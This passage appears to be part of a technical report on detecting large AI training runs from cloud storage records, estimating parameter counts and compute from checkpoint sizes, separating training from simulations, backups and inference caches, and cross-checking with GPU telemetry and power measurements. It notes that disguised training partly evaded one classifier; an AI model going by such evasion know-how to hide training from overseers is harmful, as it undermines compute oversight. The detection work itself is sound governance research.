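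Short outages can be hard to detect from checkpoint times. Half of the Beam run's recoveries took less than 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step. On a run that saves every two hours, such a delay might look like ordinary variation if the failure came just after a save. But the Beam run spent only 77 percent of its time on work that it kept, so it lost an average of about 70 minutes per recovery. Most of that loss must have come from repeated work or a few long outages, either of which would make checkpoints noticeably late.

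Some stops in training are planned. The Apertus software saved a final checkpoint shortly before each job reached its time limit, and the next job continued from there. An extra, early checkpoint followed by a gap therefore suggests a planned stop. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers shared the supercomputer with other users and for a time trained only on nights and weekends. A storage operator would have seen the checkpoint writes stop during working hours and resume later. An operator who counted those gaps as failures would greatly overestimate the failure rate, and one who treated each return as a new run would mistake one long training run for many short ones.

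### Changes in the settings

An abrupt, lasting change in the interval usually means that somebody changed the run's settings. When Solar Open's developers moved from 4,000-token to 32,000-token texts, each step took longer and the interval rose from 133.5 to 199 minutes. The interval then fell to 81.5 minutes when they moved to 100,000-token texts. Longer texts can't explain the drop, so the developers must also have chosen to save more often.

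A provider can't tell from a change in the time between checkpoints alone what caused it. Meta twice doubled the amount of text in each of Llama 3's training steps during the run. If it saved a checkpoint after a set number of steps and kept the number of GPUs fixed, each doubling would have made the time between checkpoints nearly twice as long, just as removing half of the GPUs would have. A provider can rule out a reduction in GPUs by checking how many machines the tenant is using, but it would have to ask the tenant whether the steps had become larger or the developer had decided to save less often.

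## How accurately does write volume reveal model size?

Write volume can reveal a model's parameter count to within a few percent if the observer knows how the run stores its state. Without that knowledge, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of seven. The calculation is a single division:

parameters = bytes in one checkpoint / bytes per parameter

At the usual 14 bytes per parameter, a 1 TB checkpoint implies about 71 billion parameters. Both numbers on the right can be wrong, and their errors multiply:

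estimate / true count = (measured bytes / true bytes) × (actual bytes per parameter / assumed bytes per parameter)

Suppose other traffic makes a checkpoint look 4 percent too large, and the run stores 12 bytes per parameter while the observer assumes 14. The estimated parameter count is then 1.04 × 12/14, or about 89 percent, of the true count. Watching the run for longer improves the measurement of checkpoint size but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about bytes per parameter.

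### Measuring one checkpoint

The simplest method is to add up everything written during a burst and subtract the storage system's normal traffic. This works best when the drain is short. If an 11.2 TB checkpoint drains in 3.6 minutes while other programs write 2 GB per second, the burst includes about 0.43 TB of unrelated data, equal to 4 percent of the checkpoint's size. If the drain takes 20 minutes, it includes 2.4 TB, or 21 percent. The observer can estimate the other traffic from the gaps between bursts, as long as there are gaps and the traffic is fairly steady.

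A single burst may be unusual, so it is better to group and average many, as Lockwood did in the 2025 analysis for VAST. If individual measurements have random errors of about 5 percent, the average of 100 bursts has a random error of about 0.5 percent.

Grouping can go wrong when a tenant trains several models at once. Models with 70 and 80 billion parameters have checkpoints of 0.98 and 1.12 TB. Grouping them together would give a center of about 1.05 TB, which implies a 75-billion-parameter model that doesn't exist. Two runs can also write at the same moment, producing one burst that contains both checkpoints. If they save every 30 and 40 minutes, this happens only once every two hours, so the size of most bursts still matches a single checkpoint.

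Interrupted drains usually differ noticeably in size from complete ones. If a server fails after 3.4 TB of a 5.67 TB checkpoint has arrived, the partial burst implies 243 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. If an upload fails at the same point and the software immediately restarts it from the beginning, the two attempts can look like one burst of 9.07 TB, which implies 648 billion. Neither error matters much if the observer has hundreds of complete checkpoints for comparison.

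Duplicate copies are harder to notice because they inflate every write burst. If the tenant's file system keeps two copies, a 405-billion-parameter model looks like one with 810 billion, no matter how many checkpoints the observer measures. Only file-level records could show that the tenant saved a single set of files.

An observer who measures checkpoint size by the growth in stored data can underestimate it, because runs delete old checkpoints. A run that keeps only its three latest checkpoints might write a new 5.67 TB checkpoint and then delete an old one of the same size. Hourly capacity readings would show no growth. If the deletion starts before the drain finishes, even readings taken every second would show growth of less than 5.67 TB. Deletions don't affect the total bytes written, so that total is the better measure of size.

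An observer may also need to measure more than one burst of writes to estimate the size of the whole model. The system described in *LayerCheck* (2026), for example, saves a small subset of layers at a time.

### Testing the 14-byte assumption

Lockwood assumed 14 bytes per parameter for every model and gave a systematic uncertainty of about 15 percent, which corresponds to roughly 12 to 16 bytes. If a run actually stores 12 bytes per parameter, the true parameter count is 17 percent above the estimate, and if it stores 16, the true count is 12.5 percent below.

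BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, provides a test. The BigScience research collaboration trained it on a French supercomputer in 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, a full checkpoint took up 2.3 TB, of which the 16-bit weights were 329 GB. BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states* contains a copy of one full checkpoint and lists its size as 2.51 TB. The two checkpoint sizes agree if the 2.3 TB figure is in binary units.

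Dividing 2.51 TB by 14 bytes per parameter gives 179 billion parameters, which is 2 percent too high. This is probably because the software stored one table twice. BLOOM has an unusually large vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so its token table takes up 7.2 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 3.6 billion parameters. The training software placed this table at both ends of the model. Counting it twice gives 179.6 billion parameters, which at 14 bytes each comes to 2.51 TB.

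Reading the 2.3 TB as decimal would give 164 billion parameters, which is 7 percent too low. A provider that counts the bytes itself can avoid this problem, but anyone testing the method against published checkpoint sizes has to be careful. MLCommons lists the largest MLPerf Storage checkpoint at 15 TB and Micron lists it at 18,000 GB, which would imply 1.07 and 1.29 trillion parameters respectively.

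The 14-byte assumption also works for the 3-billion-parameter model that Gossman and colleagues studied. Its 42 GB checkpoint implies exactly 3 billion parameters.

However, both models use the conventional version of Adam, and many newer models don't. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published training methods use Muon as their main optimizer. If Muon's single running average takes 32 bits, a full checkpoint has about 10 bytes per parameter, and the true parameter count is 40 percent higher than the 14-byte estimate, well outside Lockwood's 15 percent.

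Using Adam for the token tables raises the figure slightly above 10 bytes, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a run that trains even these tables with a single-average optimizer. The run uses Adam only for parameters outside the large matrices, such as biases and scaling factors. These are a tiny share of the model, so almost every parameter has only one running average.

A model trained with Adam can also have a smaller checkpoint than Lockwood assumed. Storing Adam's averages in 16 bits brings DeepSeek-V3's checkpoint down to 6.71 TB, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports no observable loss of performance from doing so. Dividing that size by Lockwood's 14 bytes per parameter gives 479 billion parameters, 29 percent below the true 671 billion.

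Another version of Adam needs only 6 bytes per parameter, according to a comparison in *M+Adam*. It stores the weights and both averages in 16 bits, with no 32-bit copy. To avoid losing small changes to the weights, it rounds each new value up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Assuming 14 bytes per parameter would put such a model at 43 percent of its true size.

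Lockwood's estimates therefore depend on how many of the runs used these methods, which the storage records don't show. The models in the 2025 analysis ranged from 45 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters, and in 2026 Lockwood gave a range of 36 billion to 1.3 trillion. At 14 bytes per parameter, the 2026 range corresponds to checkpoints of about 0.5 to 18 TB. If the largest checkpoint had 10 bytes per parameter instead, its model had 1.8 trillion parameters. Neither analysis compares an estimate with a model of known size.

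Lockwood says the uncertainty doesn't materially change the conclusions. This is reasonable, because those conclusions mainly concern how much bandwidth training needs, which depends on the number of bytes, regardless of what they contain. But a regulator who wanted to know a model's size would need to test the assumption first.

### Three readings of a 5.67 TB burst

Suppose a provider sees a tenant write 5.67 TB. Even if the measurement is perfect, the burst could come from three very different models.

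| What the burst contains | Bytes per parameter | Implied parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, master weights and two 32-bit averages | 14 | 405 billion |
| Weights, master weights and two 16-bit averages, or one 32-bit average | 10 | 567 billion |
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2.8 trillion |

All three sizes are realistic. Llama 3 405B matches the first row, and DeepSeek-V3 is somewhat larger than the model in the second. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is as large as the model in the last row. The company's Kimi site describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

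The tenant's behavior can help rule out the largest model. If a job reads the whole 5.67 TB after a failure and then keeps saving at the same interval, the files probably include the optimizer state that the run needs to resume exactly.

The number of accelerators can also help rule out some model sizes. Training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at 10 bytes per parameter, plus 2 for the gradient, takes about 34 TB of memory. A tenant with 256 accelerators of 80 GB each has only 20 TB, so it couldn't train that model unless the software kept some of the state in the servers' main memory. Models with 405 and 567 billion parameters would need about 6.5 and 6.8 TB, so this check can't separate them.

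### Using smaller files to tell the models apart

A separate weights-only checkpoint, exported for testing or release, is the most useful clue, because it can show how many bytes per parameter the full checkpoint contains. If the export stores the weights in 16 bits, then

bytes per parameter = 2 × full checkpoint / weights-only checkpoint

In the example, a 0.81 TB export would be one-seventh of the burst, implying 14 bytes per parameter and a 405-billion-parameter model. A 1.13 TB export would be one-fifth, implying 10 bytes per parameter and 567 billion parameters. For BLOOM, the published sizes of 2.3 TB and 329 GB give a ratio of 7.0. The observer doesn't need to know whether the units are decimal or binary, as long as both sizes use the same ones.

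This method fails if the export stores weights in fewer bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 4-bit expert weights. Experts make up most of such a model, so an export would be roughly 0.8 TB. An observer who assumed 2 bytes per parameter would estimate only 400 billion parameters. The observer should be able to detect the mistake from the full checkpoint. At 10 bytes per parameter, it would be 16 TB, 20 times as large as the export, and the formula would give an impossible 40 bytes per parameter.

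Without an export, an observer with file-level records can compare the files within the checkpoint, such as DeepSpeed's separate weight and optimizer files. A 5.67 TB checkpoint with 14 bytes per parameter would have 0.81 TB of weights and 4.86 TB of optimizer files, a ratio of 1 to 6. With 10 bytes per parameter, it would have 1.13 TB of weights and 4.54 TB of optimizer files, a ratio of 1 to 4. A weights-only checkpoint would have no optimizer files.

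The 3-billion-parameter model that Gossman and colleagues studied fits this pattern. At 12 bytes per parameter, its master weights and averages should take up 36 GB, or 9 GB (8.4 GiB) for each of the four GPUs. Their paper lists the largest file as 8 GB.

An observer has to add up all the shards to estimate a checkpoint's size, because individual shards vary widely. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each GPU saved between 1 MB and 4 GB, so multiplying the size of one shard by the number of GPUs (16,384) could give anything from 16 GB to 66 TB.

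Some software removes even the size difference between weight and optimizer files. If TorchSnapshot split the 5.67 TB burst into 512 MB pieces, all three cases would produce roughly 11,000 files of nearly equal size, and an observer could not use those sizes to infer the number of bytes per parameter.

Accurate file names can quickly show what a checkpoint contains, but names can mislead even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *Update README.md*, a discussion about BLOOM's files, ybelkada proposed replacing a link to "bloom-optimizer-states" because the repository supposedly held only optimizer state, then accepted a correction that it also held the weights. An observer who trusted the name would have divided the total size by 12 bytes per parameter and estimated 209 billion parameters, 19 percent too many.

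### From parameters to training computation

Even an exact parameter count doesn't show how much computation a run used. For a dense model, the usual approximation is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much work, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3 405B, which trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as Meta's figure.

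The approximation leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for training Llama 3 405B on one 8,192-token text, 9 percent more than the approximation gives. The gap grows with longer texts.

Checkpoints don't reveal how many tokens a model has trained on, because their size stays the same throughout the run. For example, a 405-billion-parameter model crosses the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, but its checkpoints are the same size before and after that point.

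An observer could guess the number of training tokens from the model's size. The best-known rule, named Chinchilla after a Google DeepMind model, is about 20 tokens per parameter. For Llama 3 405B, it gives 8.1 trillion tokens, about half the actual number. The rule is far less accurate for recent mixture-of-experts models, which, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, train on many more tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per active parameter.

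File or folder names sometimes include the number of training steps. The BLOOM checkpoint, for example, is in a folder called "global_step95000". But to convert steps to tokens, the observer has to know how many tokens each step uses. Llama 3 405B used about 16 million tokens per step for most of its training, while DeepSeek-V3 used about 63 million. At these rates, 95,000 steps would mean about 1.5 trillion or 6 trillion tokens.

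The volume of training data a job reads might also help. At 4 bytes per token, Llama 3's training text would take up about 62 TB. But a run can use the same text several times or load more than it uses, and storage records don't show which parts the accelerators process.

A provider can estimate computation more directly from accelerator-hours, which developers also use for planning. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose developers based their computing budget on about 70 days with 512 NVIDIA B200 accelerators, or 860,000 accelerator-hours. A provider renting out those machines would have the same number in its billing records.

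Meta reported that training Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100 accelerators. During most of the training, each accelerator performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40 percent of its 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, the reported hours amount to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If only 90 percent of the time went to useful training, the total is 4.0 × 10²⁵, about 5 percent above Meta's figure.

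The provider can now combine this with the checkpoint size to estimate the number of tokens:

tokens ≈ computation / (6 × parameters) = 4.0 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 16.4 trillion

The actual number was 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is close, but it uses Meta's own figure for the speed. A provider that knew only that accelerators usually reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak would estimate 3.0 to 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations and 12 to 20 trillion tokens. The range would be wider if the provider also didn't know the numerical precision, because an H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

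A wrong parameter count changes the estimate of tokens but not the estimate of computation. If the provider assumed the same checkpoint came from a 567-billion-parameter model, it would estimate 11.7 trillion tokens, and if it assumed a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, it would estimate 2.3 trillion. The estimated computation would be 4.0 × 10²⁵ in every case, so the provider doesn't need the write volume to compare a known run with a legal threshold.

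The volume can still help check whether one run could have used all the accelerator-hours. Suppose a tenant used as many hours as it took to train Llama 3 405B but wrote only 112 GB checkpoints, which imply an 8-billion-parameter model. To use all those hours, that model would have had to train on more than 800 trillion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so most of the computation must have gone to something else.

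The accelerator-hours may also be incomplete because, as Ansari points out, each provider's records cover only its own machines. If a developer splits a run equally between two providers, each records half the hours, but a provider that stores the checkpoints receives the full copy. That provider would estimate the parameter count correctly but the token count at half its true value.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the amount of training, is possible when a developer continues training an existing model. DeepSeek-V3's main training took 2.664 million accelerator-hours, a later stage that trained it to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000. If saved in the same way, checkpoints from all three stages would be the same size, even though the last stage used about one five-hundredth as many hours as the first.

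### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, the computation formula uses the number of active parameters, but a checkpoint's size indicates only the total. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Using all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model over the threshold.

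The higher figure is impossible for a run of 2.664 million accelerator-hours. Each accelerator would have had to perform about 6.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly three times an H100's peak speed even in 8-bit arithmetic. The lower figure requires about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is reasonable.

A provider usually wouldn't know the number of tokens, so it couldn't make this comparison. If it worked back from the correct computation and the total parameter count, it would estimate 0.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 per parameter. Developers rarely train a large model from scratch on so little text, so the estimate would suggest either a mixture-of-experts model or further training of an existing one. The provider would need more information to tell which.

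Nor is there a fixed correction for mixture-of-experts models. The table includes *Kimi K3*, whose model card gives 104 billion active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Error from using the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 times |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 times |
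| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 times |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 times |

An observer who knew that a model was a mixture of experts could divide its total parameter count by 24 and come within 40 percent of the active count for all five such models in the table. The same division would give 17 billion active parameters for Llama 3 405B, a dense model that uses all 405 billion, so the observer first has to find out which type of model the tenant is training.

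## What else could produce the same writes?

Estimates of model size are valid only if the writes came from training, but scientific simulations can produce almost the same pattern. Like training runs, they save their state regularly so they can recover from hardware failures. Backups, data preparation and inference servers also write large volumes, but their timing or reads usually differ from those of training.

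### Scientific simulations

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues report in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024) that 11 of 16 typical applications at US laboratories use some form of checkpointing. Those 11 make up 97 percent of the laboratories' workload.

*Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes the closest match to a large training run, a simulation of the history of the universe called Frontier-E. The simulation ran for 196 hours on 9,000 servers of the Frontier supercomputer and followed four trillion particles. After each of its 625 time steps, it saved a checkpoint of 150 to 180 TB. The servers wrote each checkpoint to their own drives in tens of seconds, then copied the files to shared storage in the background and deleted outdated ones. The checkpoints and scientific results together came to more than 100 PB.

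Frontier-E's writes were about 19 minutes apart on average. The shared file system accepted between 0.75 and 3.7 TB per second, so a drain took between 40 seconds and four minutes, or about 4 to 21 percent of the average interval. In Lockwood's 2026 analysis for VAST, that share was between 4.8 and 22.2 percent for half of the 931 jobs. An observer who mistook Frontier-E for a training run and assumed 14 bytes per parameter would estimate that the model had 11 to 13 trillion parameters.

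Over time, an observer would see the gaps between the simulation's bursts grow, because simulating the late universe takes more work once matter has clumped together. An early step took only a few minutes, so later ones must have taken longer than the 19-minute average. The simulation's checkpoints also varied in size by up to 20 percent. By contrast, checkpoints of Solar Open, the 102-billion-parameter model whose training *From Detection to Recovery* describes, stayed at about 1.3 TB throughout 55 days of records, even though the peak write rate fell from 43 to 31 GB per second.

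Other simulations, such as those that store a fixed number of values on a fixed grid, can save the same volume every time. *2HOT* (2013) describes an older cosmological simulation that wrote a file of 69 billion particles in about six minutes and was planned to write one every four hours. At 5 to 10 GB per second, the typical rate at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that file would be 1.8 to 3.6 TB, the same size as a checkpoint of a model with 130 to 260 billion parameters. A storage operator who looked only at the size and spacing of these writes would have little reason to doubt that they came from training.

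A burst of reads at restart doesn't distinguish training from simulation either, because a simulation also has to load its last checkpoint after a failure. The volume of the reads may help. When Solar Open's training restarted, each server loaded about 200 GB, or 12 TB across the 60 servers. The total was nine times the size of the checkpoint, partly because the servers were also loading training data. In a simulation, each server mostly needs its own part of the state, so the total should be closer to the size of one checkpoint. But a training run that reads one copy and shares it over the network would look the same as a simulation.

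Retained checkpoints are more useful evidence. According to *stdchk* (2007), scientists often don't keep checkpoints after a simulation finishes successfully. AI developers have more reasons to keep them, such as testing the model at different stages. Solar Open's 523 checkpoints came to about 680 TB, and the data on its storage system grew by about 510 TB over the same period, mainly because of checkpoints. A long series of retained checkpoints therefore suggests training, but deletion is only weak evidence against it, since many training runs also delete old checkpoints.

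A provider can also compare the checkpoint's size with the memory of the hardware it has rented out. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) gives about 20 percent of each server's memory as a typical simulation checkpoint, so a simulation on twice as many servers saves twice as much. A training run saves only one replica of the model, however many it has. Solar Open's checkpoint was only 1.4 percent of the memory on its 480 GPUs. This comparison doesn't always separate the two, because the checkpoint from the Frontier-E simulation was only 3 to 4 percent of GPU memory, and a training run with a single replica could save well over 20 percent.

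Some simulations write two series of files. The plasma simulation in *Leveraging HPC Profiling & Tracing Tools to Understand the Performance of Particle-in-Cell Monte Carlo Simulations* (2023) saved measurements every 100 steps and checkpoints every 333. A training run that exports its weights for testing also writes two series, but its full checkpoints are usually five to seven times as large as its 16-bit exports. A simulation would match that ratio only by chance.

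### Backups and machine snapshots

A tenant that runs 100 virtual machines and saves the 50 GB of memory in each one every hour would produce hourly bursts of 5 TB, the same size as a checkpoint of a 357-billion-parameter model at 14 bytes per parameter. The bursts would be constant in size and even more regularly spaced than those from most training runs.

The timing of the writes is the best clue for telling a snapshot program from a training run. A snapshot program usually follows the clock, so its bursts begin at the same minute of every hour. Training software usually saves after a set number of steps, and Solar Open's median interval of 133.5 minutes had no fixed relation to the time of day. If a training run fails and loses 35 minutes, all its later checkpoints come 35 minutes later, whereas a snapshot program that misses one save makes the next at the usual time.

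File backups vary more in size than checkpoints, because many backup programs copy only what has changed since the last backup. A full backup can have a constant size, but the program has to read everything it copies. If the originals are on the same storage system, the operator sees roughly equal reads and writes at the same time. A training run writes its checkpoint from the servers' memory, so it reads very little from storage during the write.

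### Data preparation

Before training, developers filter text, decode video and pack the results into large files. Chen and colleagues describe a text dataset at ByteDance with about 20 TB in 20,000 files, and a multimodal one with 6 PB in more than three million files. ByteDance packs multimodal data into files of about 20 GB, so a detector that looked only for many large files of equal size could mistake them for checkpoint shards.

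A data preparation job reads raw data as it writes, and normally keeps writing until it has processed all of it. It doesn't need to write the same volume again every half hour, as a training run might when saving checkpoints. It also keeps adding to the amount of data stored, whereas a training run that keeps only its latest few checkpoints soon stops adding to it.

Vector database writes are easier to confuse with checkpoints. These databases store text or images as lists of numbers so that software can search for items with similar meanings, and they need an index to do this quickly. Vaske (2026), in *Enabling AI Storage Benchmark Evolution at the Pace of AI*, estimates that an index for a billion items takes up 100 GB to 1 TB. Databases divide their data into shards, and typically rebuild a shard's whole index once new items make up about 2 percent of it. Vaske estimates that this happens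 40 to 50 times a day, or about every half hour.

A frequently rebuilt index could look like a checkpoint of a small or medium-sized model. But if each rebuild adds 2 percent and nobody deletes anything, the index will be 2.4 times as large after 45 rebuilds. A database that replaces old items with new ones could stay the same size, but its rebuilds would still depend on how quickly new data arrived, so they would probably be less frequent at quiet times of day.

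### Inference servers

An inference server answers users' requests with a finished model. For every token it reads, the model computes "keys" and "values" that it needs again for each later token. Servers store these in an attention cache, usually called a KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. In Vaske's example, a request of about a million tokens to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick produces a 15.6 GB cache that takes eight Nvidia B200 accelerators 140 seconds to compute.

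Saving the cache is especially useful for AI agents, which send the whole history of a task back to the model at each turn. *Gandalf* (2026) uses two one-day records of the coding agent Claude Code to estimate that typical models would generate 81 to 240 TB of cache a day. A training run that saved Llama 3 405B's 5.7 TB checkpoint once an hour would write 136 TB a day, so daily totals can't distinguish saved cache from checkpoints.

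Within a day, cache writes look very different from checkpoint writes. They follow users' requests and vary with the length of each conversation, so there is no reason to expect the same volume at regular intervals. The amount also depends on how much the requests repeat each other. *Characterizing Predictability-Latency Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache for LLM Serving* (2026) tested a widely used caching program with four kinds of requests. The program's newer version avoided most duplicate writes only when the requests were exact repeats, and it still wrote gigabytes when they varied in more realistic ways.

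Servers also read the cache back continually, while a training run reads a checkpoint mainly when it restarts. MLPerf Storage added a cache test in version 3.0, and StorageReview reports the results as read speeds, with the fastest system reaching 1,623 GiB per second. Many caches never reach global storage, because servers can keep them on their own drives.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

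Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are kinds of training, so a detector that flags them as training is correct. But they can leave records that differ from those of a long initial training run, and a rule about large runs may not cover them.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights produces checkpoints as large as those from the original training, but usually for a much shorter time. Training only an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model might read 140 GB of weights at the start and then save about 3 GB at a time. On a storage system where other programs write 2 GB per second, each save equals 1.5 seconds of ordinary traffic, so an observer is more likely to notice the large read than the writes.

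In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, software or people score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many systems generate the answers on separate inference servers, which need new weights as training progresses. The training servers can send the weights directly over the network, which leaves nothing in the storage records, or write them to shared storage for the inference servers to read.

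A training run for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model that transferred its weights through shared storage every five minutes would write 140 GB each time, or 40 TB a day. If 50 inference servers each read a full copy, they would read 7 TB in total after every write. The run might also write a full checkpoint of 980 GB every hour or so. Small, frequent writes, each followed immediately by much larger reads, would therefore suggest reinforcement learning.

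ByteDance sends weights to inference servers through storage, although Chen and colleagues describe this for testing models during their initial training. About every thousand training steps, a separate cluster fetches the latest checkpoint, often from another data center, and merges the shards. For one large multimodal model, the cluster read 2.6 TB, discarded the optimizer state and wrote 1.7 TB in about two hours. It then wrote another 1.4 TB while rearranging the model for its own accelerators. At 18 seconds per step, this cycle would repeat about every five hours.

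The model is being trained elsewhere, but an operator who saw only the testing cluster's storage would find regular writes of a constant size and might conclude that the training was happening there. The large reads before each write are the clue that it isn't, because a cluster training the model would already have the weights in memory.

The table shows what an observer would infer from some of these writes by assuming 14 bytes per parameter. Only the Solar Open writes came from a training run.

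| Source of the writes | Volume each time | Interval | Inferred parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-E simulation | 150–180 TB | 19 minutes on average | 11–13 trillion |
| 2HOT simulation | 1.8–3.6 TB (estimated) | 4 hours | 130–260 billion |
| Hourly machine snapshots (hypothetical) | 5 TB | 1 hour | 357 billion |
| Index of a billion items, kept in one shard | 0.1–1 TB | about 30 minutes | 7–71 billion |
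| ByteDance's merged test copies | 1.7 TB | about 5 hours | 124 billion |
| Solar Open training run | 1.3 TB | 134 minutes | 93 billion (actually 102 billion) |

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a rare mistake matters when large training runs are much rarer than other work. Consider a hypothetical provider with 10,000 workloads, of which 50 are large training runs. Its detector catches 95 percent of those runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else:

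- true alarms: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, or about 48
- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5, or about 100

Only about a third of the 148 alarms are correct, even though the detector seems very accurate. For nine in ten to be correct, the detector could raise only about five false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 workloads were large training runs, the same detector would raise 950 true alarms and 90 false ones. Its alarms would therefore be much more reliable on clusters that mostly train models than across a general-purpose cloud. VAST's analyses don't give a false-alarm rate, so nobody can yet do this calculation for a real storage-based detector.

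With 148 alarms, the provider could investigate each one. It could ask the customers what they are doing, as Heim and colleagues propose for doubtful cases, or look at other records first.

### Checking doubtful cases with other records

Training runs write checkpoints so that they can recover from failures, and simulations do so for the same reason. The accelerators' activity and power use come from the computation itself, and training includes work that a simulation or an inference server doesn't do, such as updating a model's weights. Three studies from 2026 look for signs of this work.

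*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Rahman and Tajdari, describes a way to detect training from nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs report to software, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognize training from 30 seconds of readings.

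The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of samples correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other samples. Nearly half of the training runs were deliberately disguised. In the hardest cases, the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and an improved classifier recognized 43 to 87 percent of the disguises that were new to it.

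A method with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would produce about 300 false alarms if it checked all 10,000 workloads, which is far too many. It is much more useful for checking the 148 workloads that the storage detector has already flagged. If the two methods made unrelated mistakes, and the rates for 30-second samples applied to whole workloads, about 47 of the 48 true alarms would remain, but only about 3 of the 100 false ones.

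The mistakes may well be related. Suppose 40 of the 100 false alarms came from small training jobs. The classifier would correctly identify nearly all of them as training, so the provider would have about 47 large runs and 41 false alarms. The provider would then need checkpoint sizes and accelerator-hours to separate the large runs from the small ones. The classifier would be better at removing simulations, although Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs at a time and nothing comparable to Frontier-E.

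A provider that rents out bare-metal servers may be unable to read the GPU measurements, but it can measure electricity. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They collected 930 five-second samples at ten million readings a second, covering 17 open models, each doing both training and inference, and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

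The clearest sign of training in the power signal was the weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step more than arithmetic, which would explain why the signal becomes quieter. The same step changes the weights and running averages that fill a checkpoint. Training an adapter updates few weights, so it leaves a shorter trace in the power signal and a smaller checkpoint. Power signals and checkpoint writes are therefore both weaker evidence of adapter training, and combining them helps less than it would for full training.

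The probe's accuracy on real simulations is also uncertain. Most of the 25 non-AI workloads were single operations, such as sorting or matrix multiplication, that the GPU repeated in a loop, whereas a simulation mixes many operations. The inference samples covered only reading a prompt, not generating an answer.

Kimpson and colleagues study a meter for a whole facility, which would be much easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In large training runs, power rises while the accelerators compute and falls while they exchange gradients. The researchers assume this cycle repeats about once a second. They divide a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measure the strength of each frequency in each piece, and look for a strong frequency that changes only gradually.

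In simulated electricity data, the method detected the main training run at least 96 percent of the time, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Each simulation included either the main training run or inference, with several smaller training jobs in the background. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

That false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording. A day has 288 of them, so a facility with no large training run would still produce about three false detections a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines evidence from many recordings. It raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days.

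Real training runs may be slower than the simulated ones. The five ByteDance jobs that Chen and colleagues examined took 8 to 19 seconds per step, while the method searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Faster components of the same signal might still fall in that range, and the meter's operator could search for slower cycles by using longer pieces. However, Kimpson and colleagues didn't test the method on steps that long. Other regular work can also trigger the method, including some batch inference and non-AI programs that repeat a similar cycle.

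Storage records could rule out some of these false alarms. A batch inference job may have a regular power cycle, but it has no training state to save every half hour. GPU records can also help identify false storage alarms. On Solar Open's cluster, the GPUs were more than 99 percent busy except for brief dips at each checkpoint, exactly when the writes began. A backup of unrelated files wouldn't normally make every GPU pause at once. A simulation might, so the provider would still need to look at what the GPUs were doing between the pauses.

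## How much must a run still write when its state is kept in memory?

A run that keeps recovery copies in its servers' memory might need to write a full checkpoint to global storage only about once a day. The copies are enough to recover from nearly all hardware failures, but not from a power loss across the whole site or an undetected fault that has corrupted every copy. In practice, developers seem to write more often. For example, Meta's design for training on about 100,000 GPUs recovers by copying state from healthy servers but still saves a full checkpoint about every 33 minutes.

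### Copies in another server's memory

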